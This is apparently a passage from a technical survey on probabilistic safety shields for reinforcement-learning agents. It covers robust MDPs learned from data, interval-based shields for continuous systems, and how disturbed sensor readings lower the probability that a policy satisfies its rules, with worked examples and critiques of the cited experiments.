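| 1,000 | 100 | 0.082 to 0.120 | 0.806 to 0.859 |

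A designer who uses only the observed rate gets 5/6 in every row and would accept the policy for P≥0.8 after ten trials. The interval supports that conclusion only in the last row. "Always push", with a satisfaction probability of 11/15 (0.733), has the better worst case after ten trials, but "always cool" has a slightly better one after 100.

All the intervals have to be correct at once. If each fails with probability at most τ and there are ψ transitions, the chance that at least one fails is at most ψτ. One experiment uses a grid with 225 states and five actions, so there are up to 225² × 5 = 253,125 transitions. For an overall confidence of 95%, τ must then be about 2 × 10⁻⁷. The intervals are still only about 2.7 times as wide as separate 95% intervals, because the width grows slowly as τ falls.

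Transitions that never occur in the data are a bigger problem. Suppose 1,000 samples from the finished state s₂ all stay there. The 95% interval for the probability of moving from s₂ to the warning state runs from 0 to almost 0.004. An adversary can use this transition repeatedly, so the machine eventually gives two warnings in a row with probability 1. The worst-case satisfaction probability is therefore 0 for any finite number of samples.

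To handle this, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume either that the graph of the MDP is known or that every possible transition has probability at least p_min, for a known p_min. In the second case, they add up the lower ends of the intervals for all transitions they have seen from a state under an action. If the sum exceeds 1 − p_min, the remaining probability is less than p_min, so no other transition is possible. For an action that always has the same result, with p_min = 0.01 and τ = 2 × 10⁻⁷, ruling out other transitions takes about 1,600 samples.

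### A shield for the worst case

The shield uses an upper bound β on the probability of violation in each state of the product of the robust MDP and the bad-prefix automaton. The robust Bellman operator B recalculates these bounds. In a violated state, its value is 1. In every other state s, it is

(Bβ)(s) = inf over actions a of sup over distributions μ in 𝒫(s, a) of the average of β(s′) under μ.

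Here 𝒫(s, a) is the set of possible distributions for action a in state s. The agent picks the action that minimises the risk, and the adversary picks the distribution that maximises it. When the probabilities are given as intervals, the adversary's choice is easy to compute. We give every next state the lower end of its interval, then distribute the remaining probability in decreasing order of β, without exceeding the upper end of any state's interval.

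As with the certificates for a known model, β is a valid upper bound if Bβ ≤ β in every state. For r between 0.05 and 0.15, take β = 0.24 in s₀, 0.36 after a first warning and 0 in s₂. Then

0.7 × 0.24 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.24 and 0.85 × 0.24 + 0.15 = 0.354.

Neither result exceeds the claimed value, so the violation probability under the best policy is at most 0.24. The lowest valid bounds are 3/13 in s₀ and 9/26 after a first warning.

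The shield tracks a violation budget, which starts at the permitted probability p. At each step, the agent chooses a distribution over actions and assigns a budget to every possible next state. Each new budget must be at least β in that state, and the average new budget must not exceed the current one, even under the worst distributions.

Suppose p = 0.25, and we use the lowest valid bounds. In s₀, the agent can reserve a budget of 0.25 for returning to s₀ and 0 for finishing, which leaves 0.375 for a warning. Pushing with probability 1 requires 0.4, but the agent may push with probability up to about 0.54 if it cools from then on. If it instead reserves only the minimum of 3/13 for returning to s₀, it will have a budget of 0.44 if a warning comes at the next step, and may then push with probability 1.

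The soundness theorem says that every policy the shield allows satisfies φ with probability at least 1 − p against every adversary. It also says that the agent never runs out of permitted choices. The theorem has three conditions:

1. The system's states fall into finitely many classes, such that the class alone determines the label and the possible distributions over next classes. The original system may have infinitely many states.
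2. The bound β satisfies Bβ ≤ β on the product of these classes with the automaton.
3. The value of β at the start is at most p.

The theorem holds because the budget never grows on average and must be 1 in a violated state. The probability of reaching such a state within n steps is therefore at most the initial budget p for every n, and the same bound applies to the infinite run.

For an unknown MDP, a fourth condition is that the learned sets contain the true distributions, which holds with probability at least 1 − ψτ. The guarantee therefore combines a probability over the data with one over the runs. With 95% confidence and p = 0.01, the total probability of a violation can be as high as 0.06, of which 0.05 comes from the chance that the learned sets do not contain the true distributions.

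Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that the shield is close to optimal, so the agent loses little reward compared with the best safe policy. The loss shrinks as β approaches the lowest valid bound and the learned sets narrow around the truth. This result additionally requires that the sequence of classes and actions determine the exact sequence of states.

### Testing the robust shields

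The experiments use three simulated environments in two variants each.

| Environment | Rule | Required probability |
|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | use the fast download action at most 50 times | 0.5 |
| Media streaming, alternative | a randomly changing danger level never exceeds 20 | 0.5 |
| Colour bomb grid | never enter a bomb cell | 0.5 |
| Colour bomb grid, LTL | after each bomb, be in a medic cell for two successive steps, starting within 10 steps | 0.99 |
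| Pacman | never meet the ghost | 0.95 |
| Slippery Pacman | never meet the ghost, although one action in ten goes wrong | 0.5 |

Shields for Pacman ignore the coins, which reduces an enormous state space to 4,624 classes. In the alternative media task, the shield ignores how full the buffer is. The buffer changes at random, so the classes and actions do not determine the exact states. The soundness theorem covers this task, but the optimality result does not.

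Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared four shields. One used the true probabilities, one used point estimates (the observed rates), and two were robust shields, one with a known graph and one with a known p_min. They drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action, set the overall confidence to 95%, and trained agents with three random seeds.

Both robust shields met the required probability wherever they could be built. With few samples, the sets were sometimes too large for any policy to meet the threshold in the worst case, as in slippery Pacman. When a shield existed, small samples made it cautious and reduced the agent's reward. With more samples, the reward came close to what the agent earned under the shield with the true probabilities. Agents with shields based on point estimates often earned high rewards, but these shields frequently missed the threshold for small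 and moderate samples.

These results agree with the theory, but the evaluation is too small to confirm the stricter thresholds. Each evaluation used 15 episodes. If none contains a violation, the true violation rate can still be as high as 18% at 95% confidence, because 0.82¹⁵ is about 0.05. It takes 59 episodes without a violation to show that the rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. Combining the final evaluations from three seeds gives 45 episodes, which lowers the limit to 6.4% if none contains a violation, but that limit applies to the average rate of three different policies.

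A small sample can also make a shield that meets its threshold appear to miss it. A policy that satisfies the Pacman rule with probability exactly 0.95 has at least one violation in 15 episodes more than half the time, and its observed rate is then below the threshold. For the four tasks with a threshold of 0.5, 15 episodes are much more informative, since even three violations would be compatible with the policy meeting the threshold. The evidence for the robust shields at 0.95 and 0.99 therefore comes mainly from the proof.

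### Unknown dynamics with continuous states

Counting transitions is impossible when the system almost never visits the same state twice. Reed and Lahijanian instead assume that the next state is f(x, a) plus bounded noise, where x is the present state, a is the action and f is an unknown smooth function. They have samples of single steps and proceed as follows:

1. They estimate f by deep kernel learning. This method uses a neural network to transform the inputs and then applies Gaussian process regression, which predicts a value from similar data points and also gives a measure of its uncertainty.
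2. They bound the prediction error. The bound requires a known limit on how complicated f is, expressed as a norm in a space of smooth functions.
3. They divide the state space into regions within which the labels do not change. For each region and action, they calculate where the system can go, allowing for the prediction error, the noise and every starting point in the region. This gives a lower and an upper probability for reaching each other region.
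4. They combine the resulting interval MDP, a robust MDP whose sets come from intervals, with an automaton for the violations. Value iteration then finds the highest violation probability that any remaining policy and any adversary can produce.
5. They remove every action whose value in step 4 is at least p and repeat the calculation until nothing changes. If no action in a state is good enough, they keep the safest one and mark the state as not verified.

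The values bound the violation probability of the real system because the intervals contain its true transition probabilities. The theorem covers policies that act the same way throughout a region. A neural network may choose different actions at different points of a region, but the bound still applies because it holds for every permitted action at every point.

The method worked well on a system with two state variables. For p = 0.05, Reed and Lahijanian simulated 1,000 steps from a million random starting points in each of three test environments and saw no violation. Building the interval MDP took about 16 minutes, and computing the shield took less than a second.

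Their larger test was an Earth-observing satellite with six state variables, 35 actions and 51,450 regions. The shield was meant to keep the satellite safe for the next two steps, although the formula as printed covers only one. The algorithm verified 59.6% of the regions and found no action with a guarantee in another 20.4%. All 1,000 simulated satellites taking random actions failed within ten orbits without the shield, and none failed with it. But the algorithm found no safe action for the rule "remain safe for all time". Reed and Lahijanian suspect that their six variables leave out too much, such as which way the reaction wheels spin.

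The treatment of learning errors is another obstacle to guarantees for infinite runs. The error bound may fail with probability δ in each of the n dimensions, and step 3 adds this chance to the transition probabilities. The upper probability of every transition, including those into unsafe regions, is then at least 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. If δ is above zero, an adversary can choose the upper probability of entering an unsafe region at every step, so the worst-case violation probability over an infinite run is 1. If δ is tiny, value iteration may stop while the computed violation probability is still small, and still report actions as safe.

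An error bound that holds with certainty would solve the problem. Such a bound is possible when the noise is bounded, because the noise can then shift the prediction by only a limited amount. Another solution is to state the confidence in the error bound separately, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do. This works because the bound is either right or wrong for the whole run, so it doesn't have a new chance to fail at each step.

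The shield is also stricter than its stated goal. Every policy for the warning machine breaks the rule with probability at most 4/15, or 0.267, so no shield is necessary for p = 0.27. The algorithm would still remove "push", because with "push" allowed, the violation probability just after a first warning is 0.4. In effect, it applies the threshold in every state instead of only at the start. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call earlier shielding for interval MDPs sound but overly conservative because it fixes a set of permitted actions for each state, and this algorithm does the same. A budget lets the agent take a risk once and be careful afterwards, which is impossible with a fixed set of actions for each state.

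Finer regions make the intervals narrower and the shield less cautious, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of state variables. For the satellite, building the interval MDP already took 17 hours.

### Disturbed sensor readings

So far the agent has known the true state. Faulty sensor readings can change its actions and therefore the probabilities of paths, but the formula still applies to the true labels.

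*Secure Control in Partially Observable Environments to Satisfy LTL Specifications* (Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues, 2020) models a system that produces a random reading at each step, depending on its true state. The controller chooses an action from the reading and its own memory, while the automaton reads the label of the true next state. If the controller has finite memory, the product is again a finite Markov chain, so the usual methods give the satisfaction probability. The model also includes an adversary that takes its own actions.

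Suppose a sensor tells our agent at each warning whether the cooling system is ready. The agent cools if it is and pushes if it is not. In truth the cooling system is always ready, so with correct readings the policy is "always cool". If each reading is wrong with probability d, independently of the others, the agent pushes with probability d. The violation probability is then

(2/3) × (0.1 + 0.3d)/(0.4 + 0.6d).

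For d = 0.1 the satisfaction probability falls from 0.833 to 0.812, and for d = 1 it falls to 0.733.

We can measure a policy's robustness to such disturbances by the largest drop they can cause:

largest drop = Pr(φ) with correct readings − the lowest Pr(φ) under any permitted disturbance.

A small value means that the policy is robust. If only disturbances with d ≤ 0.1 are permitted, the largest drop in the example is about 0.022. If an attacker controls every reading, the largest drop is 0.1. No disturbance of the readings can cause a larger drop, because it can only make the agent behave like some other policy, and the worst policy for the machine has a satisfaction probability of 11/15.

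Oakley, Oprea and Tripakis (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Verification and Attack Synthesis in Stochastic Systems*, use the same measure for attacks on the transition probabilities. A Markov chain is robust for a number δ if no permitted change lowers the satisfaction probability by more than δ. They distinguish attackers who can only change the probabilities of existing transitions from attackers who can add new ones. This distinction matters for unbounded rules such as "always cool", which has a satisfaction probability of 5/6. Raising r from 0.1 to 0.15 lowers that probability by 0.064, but adding a transition from the finished state to the warning state lowers it to 0, however small the new transition's probability.

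Modelling a sensor fault as a change in transitions can exaggerate the danger. With d = 0.1, the faulty readings change each transition probability after a warning by at most 0.09. If we allow every change of that size, r can rise to 0.19, and the satisfaction probability falls to 0.725. No sensor fault could cause a probability this low, since it is below the value for the worst policy. A more accurate model lets the attacker choose the readings and leaves the system's transitions unchanged. If the policy has finite memory, the attacker's problem is then an ordinary MDP whose actions are the readings.

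Experiments suggest that the drop can be large for trained neural networks. Jiang, Liu and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained agents for two simulated driving tasks and two classical control problems. With correct readings, the agents broke their safety rules in fewer than 2% of runs. Small, bounded changes to the readings raised this rate in all four tasks, and the strongest attacks caused violations in most runs of both driving tasks. Attacks aimed at the safety rule generally did more damage than attacks aimed at the agent's reward. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for real-valued signals. The runs had fixed lengths, so the results do not give satisfaction probabilities for infinite runs.

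The paper's formal definition of a successful attack evaluates the safety rule on the disturbed readings. Taken literally, this definition would count an attack as successful if it made the sensors show a crash that never happened. The optimisation problem that the attacks are meant to solve uses the system's actual next state instead, which is correct.

The violation rate under one attack gives only a lower bound on the largest drop in the probability of satisfaction, because a stronger attack may exist. An upper bound requires a calculation over all permitted disturbances. If a shield reads the same disturbed sensors as the agent, that calculation must also include the shield's errors.
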